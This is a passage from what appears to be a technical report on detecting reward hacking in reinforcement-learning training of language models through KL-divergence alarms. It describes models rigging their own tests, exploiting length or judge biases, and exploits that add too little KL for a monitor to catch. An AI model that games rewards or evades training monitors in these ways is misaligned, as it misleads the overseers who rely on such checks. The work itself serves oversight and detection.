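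Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that GRPO's normalization can cancel the penalty a reward sets for wrong answers. Their rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With λ = 4.5, answering has a positive expected reward only if the model has more than an 82% chance of being right. But when answers are so rare that a group of G samples contains at most one, normalization turns a correct answer's reward into √(G − 1) and a wrong one's into −√(G − 1), whatever λ is. The break-even chance falls to 50%, so GRPO trains the policy to answer questions the rule was meant to make it decline. The researchers confirmed by exact calculation, and by training a small answer-or-decline component on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs, that λ has no effect when answers are this rare.

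Standardising also makes rare exploits spread sooner, because a lone success in a group of 16 gets nearly four times the advantage it would if half the group succeeded. In the earlier model without natural policy gradient's correction, the hack rate took 237 steps to rise from 1% to 10% and 33 more to reach 50%. With GRPO and groups of 16, the same calculation gives about 130 steps for the first stage and 28 for the second. The peak of KL growth hardly changes, at about 0.17 nats per step, but the period of slow growth before it is much shorter.

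The Dr. GRPO variant subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This restores the link between reward size and KL growth, so engineers should check which version each run uses before comparing KL curves between runs.

### The penalty follows a different KL from the one on the chart

Let u = π_ref/π, so that k3 = u − 1 − ln u. The value of k3 estimates KL(π‖π_ref), but its gradient estimates the gradient of a different divergence.

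1. The gradient of u is −u·∇ln π, and the gradient of −ln u is ∇ln π. Adding them gives ∇k3 = (1 − u)·∇ln π.
2. Averaging over tokens that the policy samples gives Σ π·∇ln π − Σ π_ref·∇ln π.
3. The first sum is the gradient of Σ π, which is always 1, so it is zero.
4. What remains, −Σ π_ref·∇ln π, is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π).

The chart therefore shows KL(π‖π_ref), while the optimiser reduces KL(π_ref‖π) at each position in the text the policy writes. Using k1 in the loss would be worse because its gradient is ∇ln π, which averages to zero. The penalty would then have no effect on average, even though the chart would be correct.

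The factor 1 − u, where u = π_ref/π, never exceeds 1. If training raises a token's probability from one in a thousand to one half, the factor is 0.998, while the corresponding factor in the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), ln(π/π_ref), is 6.2. If the reference probability were one in a million, the KL factor would be 13.1, but GRPO's would still be about 1. GRPO's penalty therefore resists an extremely unusual token hardly more than a moderately unusual one.

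The next table applies this to the exploit with a base rate of one in a thousand, treating the decision to use it as a single token. The last three columns show the force on the log-odds of hacking, in the same units, before the penalties are multiplied by β. The reward column assumes groups of 16 in which only hacks earn the high reward.

| Hack rate | KL on the chart (nats) | Pull back from GRPO's k3 penalty | Pull back from the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) | Push from the reward |
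|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 5.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 6.78 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

While the exploit is spreading, GRPO's penalty pulls back only about a quarter to two fifths as hard as the gradient of the charted KL would. With β = 0.04 and a 50% hack rate, the penalty's pull is 0.02, while the reward's push is 0.48. These forces balance only when about 99% of rollouts contain the exploit. Holding the final hack rate at 50% would require a β of nearly 1, no matter how little reward the exploit brings. Typical values are far lower. For example, a recipe modelled on DeepSeek-R1 in the *TRL documentation* sets β to 0.001.

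The strong pull at a 99% hack rate is also unreliable. Almost all of it comes from the 1% of rollouts that don't hack, because their tokens each have a very large u. If a batch contains none of these rollouts, the pull drops from 0.99 to about 0.01.

### Missing credit for earlier tokens

Another gap is that GRPO penalizes each token only for its own probability ratio. Yao and colleagues point out that an early token also affects which tokens follow, and so how much KL they add.

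Suppose a policy starts writing its own test function with an ordinary word whose log-ratio is 0.1, and the rest of the function adds 4 nats. GRPO's penalty gives the first word a weight of 1 − e^(−0.1) = 0.095. The full gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) gives that word a weight of 0.1 + 4 = 4.1, because this gradient also counts the later divergence that the word led to.

Yao and colleagues correct this by standardising the rewards first, then subtracting, at each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. Subtracting the KL before standardising would change the group's mean and standard deviation, and all three of their runs that did so collapsed. A possible cause, given step 3, is that when every rollout in a group earns the same reward, only the KL differences remain, and dividing by their standard deviation scales them to a standard deviation of 1, however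 small β is.

Their method, FRPO, makes the penalty match the charted KL, so the earlier account of a fixed β should describe FRPO better than it describes ordinary GRPO. FRPO doesn't always produce a better model. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, they measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.2% with FRPO and 22.0% with GRPO and the usual penalty, but a 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.2% with FRPO and 50.9% with GRPO.

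### Runs with β = 0

When β is zero and the trainer doesn't load the reference model, the dashboard either has no KL chart or shows only update KL. This also affects some GRPO variants. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* sets β to zero in its recipe for GSPO, which computes the probability ratio for whole responses.

DAPO, a widely used GRPO recipe without a KL penalty, uses dynamic sampling, which discards prompts on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, because their advantages are all zero. Suppose the policy hacks a prompt 99% of the time and each hack passes. All 16 rollouts then pass 85% of the time, so the trainer usually discards that prompt. If KL is measured only on the remaining prompts, the measurement leaves out most of the heavily hacked ones, and KL can fall while hacking spreads. Measuring KL before the filter or on a separate set of prompts avoids this problem.

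### Resetting the reference policy

Some runs keep a penalty but replace the reference policy during training. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original GRPO algorithm trains in stages and makes the latest policy the new reference after each one.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, used the same idea to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at Nvidia over eight successive runs, with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.0001. They reasoned that as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty comes to dominate the loss and leaves little room for improvement. They therefore sometimes copied the current policy into the reference and restarted the optimiser, typically when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and in some cases when KL had also spiked.

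KL from the reference is zero immediately after a reset and then grows again, so a plot of KL over a run with several resets should look like a sawtooth. An alarm that compares KL with a baseline from before the reset will be wrong afterwards, and its warm-up period has to start again.

A reset can also hide an exploit that is already spreading. If a KL spike at a 50% hack rate prompts an engineer to reset the reference, the hacking policy becomes the new baseline. As the hack rate then climbs from 50% to 99%, KL from the new reference rises by only 0.64 nats, while KL from the original reference rises by 4.0 nats. The KL values measured before and after the reset add up to 2.76 + 0.64 = 3.40 nats, but the policy's actual KL from the original model is 6.78 nats.

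Inspecting rollouts before resetting the reference policy is therefore important. Liu and colleagues ended one run after responses suddenly grew longer because the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop. They then added a reward penalty for responses that did not end properly. Resetting the reference alone would have left that behaviour in place.

### KL from the policy that wrote the rollouts

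Kaddour trained small transformers from scratch, so there was no earlier model to use as a reference. The GRPO runs penalised KL from the policy that generated the current batch, so a chart of this KL shows update KL.

The penalty still mattered for learning. In one task, the model got a reward only if it output a whole seven-token sequence correctly. The error rate was 14.5% with a penalty of β = 0.04 and 66.6% without it. For eight-token sequences, the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%. Kaddour reused each batch for several updates, and the penalty kept the policy from moving too far from the data it was learning from.

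### What happens when engineers remove the penalty

Penalizing KL from the starting model has had mixed results, which helps explain why recipes differ. The figures below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Experiment | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter vision model, visual maths | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| Yao and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model, AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 |
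| Yao and colleagues, 30-billion-parameter model, AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model, database queries | 58.5 | 60.0 |
| The same database-trained model, average over maths tests | 52.4 | 48.5 |

In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that their model learned visual maths faster without the penalty, but its score later began to fall. It also did worse on general tests of image understanding, which they attribute to forgetting. The two results from Yao and colleagues come from the same experiment with models of different sizes.

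In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to write database queries and then tested it on mathematics. Its average maths score was 60.4% before training. The usual penalty made the loss of maths ability worse. But when they penalised KL(π_ref‖π) using responses sampled from the starting model, only on prompts that model already handled well, the trained model scored 61.0% on maths. GRPO's k3 penalty follows the same direction of KL on average, but their method takes its examples from the starting model, so it doesn't depend on the current policy still producing them.

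Liu and colleagues also found that a small penalty slowed entropy collapse, although DAPO's looser clipping and an adaptive entropy bonus did too. These experiments show how a penalty affects skills and stability, but none measured whether it prevents reward hacking.

### When the penalty stops pulling back

Che and colleagues found a case in which a KL penalty fails even though it is on throughout training. Under their rule for penalising wrong answers, a policy that answers everything loses points on average. It would do best to answer only the questions it is likely to get right. They prove that, under certain conditions, training instead drives it to decline nearly everything.

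If h is the probability of declining to answer, both the reward gradient and the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) contain the factor h(1 − h), so both vanish as h approaches 1. The penalty then barely pushes the policy back, and the policy learns almost nothing from the reward about which questions to answer. The same factor explains why the fourth column of the earlier table falls to 0.11 when 99% of rollouts hack, so this kind of penalty does very little to pull back a policy that has fully adopted an exploit.

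In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B with three random seeds, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, on questions it could still answer correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the policy recovered. These runs used RLOO, so they don't test GRPO's k3 penalty. In theory, KL(π_ref‖π) keeps pulling the policy back toward the reference, but GRPO can only get that pull from sampled answers, which have almost disappeared after such a collapse.

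Average reward would mislead an engineer here, because it climbs from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering. KL from the starting model would jump clearly. If the starting model answers 88% of questions, as in Che and colleagues' simulations, total refusal raises KL to ln(1/0.12) = 2.1 nats. Spread over ten steps, that is 0.21 nats per step, well above the 20-step slope alarm's threshold of 0.058. KL would then stay almost flat, so an alarm that missed the jump would be unlikely to fire later.

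### What to log

| Training setup | What a KL chart shows | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| β above zero, fixed reference | KL from the starting model on the current batch | The same KL on a fixed set of prompts |
| β = 0 | Nothing, or update KL | KL from a saved copy of the starting model |
| Periodic resets | KL since the last reset | KL from the original starting model, with resets marked |
| Penalty on KL from the rollout policy | Update KL | KL from the original starting model |
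| Prompt filtering | Possibly only prompts with mixed results | KL on prompts that the filter never removes |

In every setup, the solution is to keep a frozen copy of the original model and measure KL from it separately from training. An engineer can do this without slowing the main run:

1. Choose a few hundred prompts and keep them fixed.
2. At regular steps, have the current policy answer them, and save the text with each token's log-probability.
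3. On another machine, compute the same tokens' log-probabilities under the original model.
4. Calculate KL per response, and plot its growth with response length and the raw rewards before standardisation.

The second model only has to score the responses, which takes much less compute than generating them. An unbiased KL estimate requires the policy's log-probabilities at the temperature used for sampling, which isn't always 1. Liu and colleagues, for example, sampled training rollouts at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

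Measuring less often saves money but makes the alarm less sensitive. A reading every five steps gives four points in a 20-step window instead of 20. With noise of 0.5 nats per reading, this raises the standard deviation of the estimated slope from 0.019 to 0.045 nats per step. Using more prompts per reading can make up for the lost precision. If the KL calculation runs hours behind training, it can still help explain a failure afterwards, but it can't serve as an online alarm.

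## Do recorded training runs show KL accelerating when hacking starts?

None of the studies below tests KL growth against known onsets of hacking. A direct test would need KL from the reference policy at every step, a known onset in the same run, and comparable runs in which the policy never hacks, and no study here has all three. Some logged KL without locating an onset, and others located onsets without reporting KL. Their results narrow down what a direct test would find but don't settle the question.

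### What practitioners report

The most specific advice comes from Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026). Verma promises 30 to 100 steps of warning from five dashboard panels taken together: entropy, the mean and spread of the rewards, KL to the reference, the gradient norm, and the share of badly formatted outputs. Verma rates entropy as the most predictive of the five.

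The 30 to 100 steps of warning also describe a collapse better than a hack, because they are measured to the moment when the reward curve visibly breaks, and hacking usually doesn't break it. In Verma's catalogue of failures, the reward stays flat or climbs while a policy hacks. In one of Verma's own runs, it climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

The catalogue gives typical steps and dashboard signs for each failure:

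| Failure | Typical steps | KL from the reference | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | 20–50 | Spikes | Entropy per token falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05; responses become identical |
| Advantage collapse | 30–80 | No change listed | All rollouts in a group score the same; gradient norm crashes |
| Repetition hacking | 50–150 | Rises | Reward flat or rising; a separate judge's score falls |
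| Length bias | 100–200 | No change listed | Responses lengthen while correctness stays flat |
| Reference drift | 100–300 | Climbs without bound | Reward rises; score on held-out tasks falls |

Verma explains reference drift as a policy gaining reward by exploiting the reward function, so two of the three failures with rising KL involve hacking. But in the catalogue, KL climbs in both of these and spikes only in entropy collapse. By this account, an alarm at step 40 more likely indicates a collapse than a hack. The catalogue lists no KL sign for length bias, which is close to hacking.

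Verma also suggests a maximum KL of about 0.5 as a starting point for engineers to adjust, but the dashboard chapter gives no unit. If the limit is 0.5 nats per response, the ordinary learning path D = 0.002·t² crosses it at step 16 with no hacking. If it is 0.5 nats per token, a 1,000-token response would have to reach 500 nats, and even the unpenalised exploit run from earlier sections ends at 6.9. The chapter doesn't report how often a KL spike preceded hacking, or how often KL spiked in a healthy run, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate from it.

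### Other causes of a KL spike

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists innocent causes of a jump in KL. The earlier models show how large a jump each cause could produce and how an engineer might recognise it.

**Learning rate.** Doubling the learning rate at step 100 of the quadratic run would raise KL growth from 0.4 to 0.8 nats per step, an increase more than twice the largest the exploit could cause (0.176). A falling learning rate can instead hide an exploit. Deng and colleagues and the CodeGrep project described below both lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, so √D should flatten as training goes on, and a line fitted to early steps would sit above the later readings. In the simple model, √D grows in proportion to the sum of the learning rates used so far, so plotting it against that sum instead of the step number removes the effect of the schedule.

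A batch of unusual prompts makes KL jump for one reading and then fall back. The 20-step slope alarm, which has a threshold of 0.058 nats per step, barely reacts, because a single reading at the end of the window must be about 4 nats too high to trigger it. If the batch also causes a bad update, the policy itself moves and KL stays at its new level. A lasting jump of only 0.8 nats is then enough to trigger the alarm.

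Waiting after the alarm fires would help distinguish a bad update from an exploit. KL growth returns to normal after one bad update, but an exploit keeps adding KL for about 44 steps as it spreads from 10% to 90% of rollouts. However, the slope alarm fires only nine steps before half of all rollouts contain the exploit, so a ten-step wait would delay the warning past that point.

When a policy collapses to writing the same response every time, its KL equals the negative log-probability of that response under the reference policy. For a 100-token response with an average log-probability of −0.4 per token, that is 40 nats. An exploit that goes from one in a thousand responses to all of them gives only 6.9 nats. A collapse should look much bigger than a hack on the KL chart, and it will also show up on the entropy panel.

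Verma's book describes a source of KL that is unrelated to learning. To save money, engineers sometimes generate rollouts with a compressed copy of the policy, whose output distribution differs slightly. Verma found that 18.6% of tokens had a probability ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with one 4-bit compression method. A constant mismatch shifts the whole KL curve and should leave its growth mostly unchanged, but switching compression on during a run could produce a jump.

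### Runs that logged KL

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGrep*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to search a code repository and name the files that another model, a coding agent, should read before fixing a bug. They used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.02 and 512 rollouts per step, and stopped at step 897. They tried three versions of the reward and plotted KL from the reference for each:

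- Version 1 scored the chosen files and line ranges, then multiplied the reward by a discount for making more than four tool calls per turn.
- Version 2 kept the score but took the discount out of the reward. It scaled each rollout's advantage by a factor based on tool calls instead.
- Version 3 also dropped the line-range score, because the coding agent never used the line ranges.

| Version | KL late in training | File-retrieval score | Rounds saved by the coding agent | Reported problem |
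|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.562 | 1.3% | High KL, little gain in efficiency |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.526 | 7% | Responses grew to about 2,000 tokens |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.576 | 15% | None |

The retrieval score runs from 0 to 1 and favours precision. The savings are measured on bugs the agent fixed, relative to the same agent without a search model.

Higher KL did not correspond to worse misbehavior in these runs. Version 2, the one in which Chen and colleagues found the policy exploiting length, had the lowest KL. Version 3 worked best and had a higher KL than version 2. Version 1 had by far the highest KL, which they attribute to the discount distorting GRPO's comparisons within each group. They don't describe it as a hack.

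These numbers are KL levels, and the growth rate could still have behaved differently. Chen and colleagues place the length problem at steps 400 to 500 but don't label an onset. KL in version 2 ended near 0.09, so any surge in those hundred steps added at most about 0.09, unless KL fell again afterwards. In version 1, KL grew by an average of 0.034 per hundred steps. If the plotted KL is an average per token, longer responses could also have lowered it, because ordinary padding adds many tokens and little KL.

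Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, recorded both KL and a measure of hacking in the same runs. The policies were about the size of GPT-2 and were trained with PPO on prompts from a public dataset of human preferences, with checkpoints every 200 steps in the main comparison. Each policy answered the same prompts at successive checkpoints, and a prompt counted as hacked if the learned reward rose from one checkpoint to the next while the score from a Claude judge fell. An OpenAI model served as a second judge.

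Abahana then fitted a logistic regression that used measurements at one checkpoint to predict which prompts would count as hacked at the next. The inputs included KL, the learned reward, both judges' scores, the reward model's uncertainty, and the length and repetitiveness of the responses. The regression had an AUROC of 0.821 and flagged about 180 of 576 test cases, including about 30 of the 38 hacks.

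This result is weak evidence about KL growth. KL's level, rather than its growth, was one of many inputs, so the 0.821 doesn't isolate KL's contribution. Abahana split the cases at random, so the same prompts and runs could appear in both training and test data, and cautions that the result may not transfer to new runs. Some of the accuracy may also come from the scoring scale, which runs from 1 to 10. A response that already scores 1 can't fall further, so it can never count as hacked at the next checkpoint.

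The hacking labels may be mostly noise. In the most aggressive setting, with no KL penalty, both scores changed in 120 of 256 cases. They rose together in 26, fell together in 27, and moved in opposite directions in 67, of which 37 counted as hacking and 30 were the reverse. If the two scores moved independently, each of these four groups would have about 30 cases, which is hard to distinguish from what Abahana observed.

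A stronger KL penalty didn't steadily reduce this kind of hacking either:

| KL coefficient | Cases counted as hacking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37 of 256 (14.5%) |
| 0.001 | 19 of 256 (7.4%) |
| 0.005 | 1 of 128 (0.8%) |
| 0.01 | 1 of 128 (0.8%) |
| 0.03 | 12 of 128 (9.4%) |

At 0.005, neither score changed in 99 of the 128 cases, so hacking was rare mainly because the responses hardly changed. Checkpoints 200 steps apart are also too sparse for an alarm. In the one-exploit run, the exploit goes from 1% to 99% of rollouts in 92 steps, and those steps could all fall between two checkpoints.

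### Runs with a known onset

Two projects identify the onset of hacking carefully but don't report KL. In one, CHERRL, Wang, Hao and colleagues used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction following and on health questions, planting one of four biases in the judge each time. Depending on the bias, the judge gave a bonus of 0.5 for particular words or closing phrases, a polite tone, self-praise, or a rigid three-part format.

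Their definition of onset requires both the gap between proxy and clean reward and the shortcut's share of top-scoring responses to pass thresholds. The gap thresholds were 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means 16% of rollouts earn the bonus.

This definition puts onset earlier than Deng and colleagues' 50% rule does. In the one-exploit run, the hack rate passes 16% at step 52 and 24% at step 58. The 20-step slope alarm fires at step 60, which is after onset by the CHERRL gap thresholds but nine steps before onset by the 50% rule.

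The six onsets were:

| Planted bias | Task | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Polite tone | Health questions | 68 |
| Closing phrases | Health questions | 91 |
| Particular words | Instruction following | 116 |
| Three-part format | Instruction following | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 478 |

The spread makes false alarms a serious problem. With the settings given earlier, the cumulative-sum test raises a false alarm about once in 940 healthy steps. The chance of a false alarm before onset is therefore about 7% if hacking starts at step 68 and about 40% if it starts at step 478. A stricter threshold would lower that chance but delay the real alarm.

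Shortcut use grew rapidly after onset in every run except the one with the format bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues also varied the bonus and logged the steps at which the shortcut's share passed certain levels. From those steps we can calculate the adoption speed in log-odds per step, then use the one-exploit formula to predict KL growth at the last level in each row. The prediction depends on the shortcut's base rate, so the table uses two possible values.

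| Bias and bonus | Growth in shortcut's share | Log-odds per step | KL growth, base rate 0.1% | KL growth, base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrases, 0.3 | 20% to 60% in 29 steps | 0.062 | 0.108 | 0.039 |
| Closing phrases, 0.5 | 20% to 60% in 18 steps | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.062 |
| Closing phrases, 1.0 | 20% to 60% in 20 steps | 0.090 | 0.157 | 0.056 |
| Format, 0.5 | 20% to 30% in 140 steps | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

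The closing phrases spread at almost exactly the speed assumed in the one-exploit run, so the assumed speed is realistic. With a base rate of 0.1%, the 20-step slope alarm should detect them at any of the three bonuses. With a base rate of 10%, only the middle row passes the threshold of 0.058, and only just. The 10% base rate may be closer to the truth, since the phrases were like "feel free to ask", which language models often write anyway. The actual shares may also be lower than the table's, because Wang, Hao and colleagues defined prevalence among top-scoring responses.

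The format bias would escape a slope alarm under either assumption, because even a 100-step window has a threshold of about 0.005 nats per step with the noise assumed earlier. Wang, Hao and colleagues think the format spread slowly because it was hard for the model to produce. When they asked for it in the prompt, the model succeeded 66% of the time, versus at least 95% for the other biases. The format hack took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% at all three bonus sizes.

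The paper reports no KL values, so nobody can check these predictions against the published results.

Deng and colleagues' SimHack dataset is much larger. For every step, it includes the text of the rollouts, the reward, and a label for each rollout: hack, correct or other. The hack label covers successful cheating, but also correct solutions that come with a rigged test function and wrong solutions whose rigged tests fail to earn the reward. The hack rate can therefore jump before the reward does.

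The list of saved quantities doesn't include KL, although recording it would have taken little extra computation. The runs used verl with a KL coefficient of 0.001 by default, so the software was probably already calculating the reference policy's probabilities at each step.

Deng and colleagues plan to release their data, which would make it possible to recover part of the missing curve. The starting models, Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, are public, so anyone with the saved text could calculate the reference log-probability of every rollout. The policy's log-probabilities would still be missing. The reference log-probabilities alone would be a much noisier signal than KL, because the probability of a whole response varies enormously between responses, and most of that variation cancels in the ratio of policy to reference probability.

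Some SimHack recipes could also provide healthy runs for comparison. For the recipe with a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, both the simulator and the group of five real runs predicted the median onset with zero error. Deng and colleagues assign the final step as the onset when hacking never reaches 50%, so probably few or none of these runs reached that level. Hacking may still have been rising below 50%, so they are imperfect controls.

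### Does the slope of another signal predict hacking?

EleutherAI tested whether the trend in an early signal predicts which exploits a model will learn. The signal was an estimate of how likely the model was to use each exploit, made while it still almost never used it. The model was GPT-OSS-20b, and the tasks were coding problems whose checkers each had one deliberate flaw, such as accepting any solution that contained a certain phrase.

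The estimate takes several steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on exploitative solutions with the reasoning left out.
2. Have the copy solve problems with reasoning, and keep the opening words of its reasoning.
3. Give those opening words to the original model, let it finish the response, and record whether it uses the exploit.
4. Weight each success by how much less likely the original model was than the copy to write those opening words.

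This method, importance sampling, is unbiased in theory, but its estimates were far too low early in training. The copied reasoning missed most of the ways the model reached an exploit, so the estimate at the first checkpoint was 3×10⁻⁹, compared with a measured rate of 2.9×10⁻⁴.

The signal's trend was more useful than its value. For each exploit type, the researchers fitted a line to the signal against the logarithm of the checkpoint number, using only the first few checkpoints. They used the slope to predict whether the model would later use that exploit in more than 10% of responses. Six cases passed that threshold and ten didn't, which gives 60 pairs of one passing and one non-passing case to rank.

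| Signal whose slope was tested | AUROC, earlier cutoff | AUROC, later cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate using reasoning from a copy of the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Estimate using reasoning from a different model | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Estimate using reasoning that Claude wrote on request | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

At the later cutoff, the best signal ranked all 60 pairs correctly, while the log-probability of example exploits ranked 27 of them correctly. This failure matters for a KL alarm because KL is also computed from the log-probabilities of text. The examples came directly after the prompt, whereas the model normally reasons first. A model can become more likely to cheat without becoming more likely to write those particular solutions in that way. KL has one advantage, since it uses text the policy actually writes, but it also adds up every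 change in that text, including changes unrelated to exploits.

The post names KL among the metrics that the researchers fitted lines to, but its results table has no column for KL.

The researchers caution that their task was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a control model trained on ordinary code and mathematics, and only two came from the model trained on exploits, so the test mostly separated a model trained to cheat from one that wasn't. They also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, partly because it gave a smoother learning curve, and smooth curves favour a slope test. Building the estimate also requires existing examples of the exploits, whereas a KL alarm appeals to engineers because it doesn't need them.

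One of their side results suggests that KL could lag behind hacking. They searched the reasoning in successful exploits for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The share of exploits with no such words fell from 62.5% at checkpoint 15 to 16.7% by checkpoint 44, and the researchers describe the early ones as looking accidental. If early exploits come from ordinary reasoning that the reference policy might also have written, they add little KL. KL growth would then speed up only when the policy started to reason about cheating, when cheating might already be common.

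### The experiment these testbeds would allow

SimHack and CHERRL together contain almost everything a proper test needs except the KL readings. A test could run as follows:

1. Train the 0.6-billion-parameter model in Deng and colleagues' coding environment, where a model can pass by writing its own tests. Train a matching set of runs in which only the real tests count, so that the loophole is the only difference.
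2. Log KL at every step, both on the training batch and on a fixed set of prompts. Deng and colleagues trained small add-on weights (LoRA) on top of a frozen model, so switching the add-on off gives the reference policy without loading a second model.
3. Choose the alarm's window and threshold using only some of the runs without the loophole.
4. Apply the alarm, unchanged, to all the other runs. Record when it fires relative to hack rates of 1%, 10% and 50%.
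5. Set rival monitors to the same false-alarm rate and compare them. The rivals should include the level of KL, the mean reward, response length, a reader who checks 20 rollouts per step, and a clock that fires at the median onset of earlier runs.

This test would need only modest compute. Showing with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 steps takes about 3,000 healthy steps without an alarm. The 0.6-billion-parameter runs in SimHack averaged 239 steps and about 13 GPU-hours each, so thirteen healthy runs would be enough. Adding thirteen hacking runs brings the total to about 350 GPU-hours, plus a few runs for step 3. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours on their dataset.

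The same procedure in CHERRL would cover cases that the coding environment lacks. The format bias tests whether an alarm can detect a slow hack, and the self-praise biases test whether it can first stay silent for 450 steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues also trained a model on each dataset with no planted bias, which gives a healthy run for comparison. An alarm should also stay silent in the two settings where the policy never hacked. Repeating some runs with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 would show how much of the signal a penalty removes.

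The comparison with mean reward would be the most informative. If KL growth can give an earlier warning than the reward curve, it should do so in the coding environment, where hacks can replace correct solutions without changing the reward. It would also have to outperform a prediction based on training time alone, since SimHack's simulator can estimate the median onset before a run starts.

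## Which exploits escape the alarm, and can any training log prove hacking?

An alarm that does well in that experiment could still miss other exploits, because it responds only to exploits that add KL. By Pinsker's inequality, which Moya and colleagues apply to hacking, raising the hack rate by x above its rate in the reference policy takes at least 2x² nats of cumulative KL. A rise of 10 percentage points could therefore take as little as 0.02 nats, and a rise of 50 points as little as 0.5. Exploits that are already common in the reference policy can come close to this minimum. For example, an exploit can go from 25% to 75% of responses with 0.55 nats. Over 300 steps, that is about 0.002 nats per step, while the 20-step slope alarm requires 0.058.

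### Rare hacks with enormous rewards

Pinsker's inequality limits how often a policy can hack at a given KL, but not how much reward each hack earns. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that policies can reach arbitrarily high mean reward at arbitrarily small KL if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

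They construct such a policy as follows:

1. Choose a high reward cutoff t and a constant c.
2. Raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their probabilities relative to one another.
3. Scale down the probability of everything else to make room.

Suppose a policy raises the probability of responses that score above a cutoff t from q to p = c/t. These responses then contribute more than c to the mean reward and add about p·ln(p/q) to the KL divergence. As t grows, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero.

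Suppose rewards under the reference policy follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.7. With c = 10, the construction gives these values:

| Reward cutoff | Responses above it, reference policy | Responses above it, new policy | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 900 million | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 900 billion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 |
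| 100,000 | 1 in 900 trillion | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |

The mean reward rises by nearly nine standard deviations in every row. Even if all 0.15 nats in the first row arrived in one step, the increase would be far below the lasting jump of about 0.8 nats that triggers the 20-step slope alarm. With an exponential tail, the same recipe would require about 10 nats at every cutoff, because ln(1/q) would grow as fast as t.

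The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but training may not find it. In the second row, the reference policy writes a high-scoring response about once in 900 billion attempts, while all of Deng and colleagues' runs produced 19.3 million rollouts. Training can't reinforce a response that the policy never writes. If the policy did write one, its reward would stand out, because it would exceed 10,000 when most rewards are between −3 and 3. A reader raised this objection under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post explaining the result. The post's author agreed and changed the claim that detection is "impossible" to "difficult", but still worries that future training methods might let a policy reach such rewards without first trying them where engineers can see. For present methods, plotting the highest reward in each batch covers most of this gap.

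Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for random token sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. They concluded that the reward models of the time were probably light-tailed, although they tested only two and could not search every sequence.

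Kwa and colleagues expect heavier tails where rewards come from real-world outcomes. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent rewarded with its trading profit could face this problem. A pass/fail verifier can't cause it, because its reward has a maximum. Hacking can still happen with light tails. True reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those proxies were related to quality, so the responses with the largest errors were also poor.

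### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that comparing two policies' actions can miss the difference that matters, because each of an agent's many actions affects the situation it faces next. In one of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy has similar action probabilities, but its patients' glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

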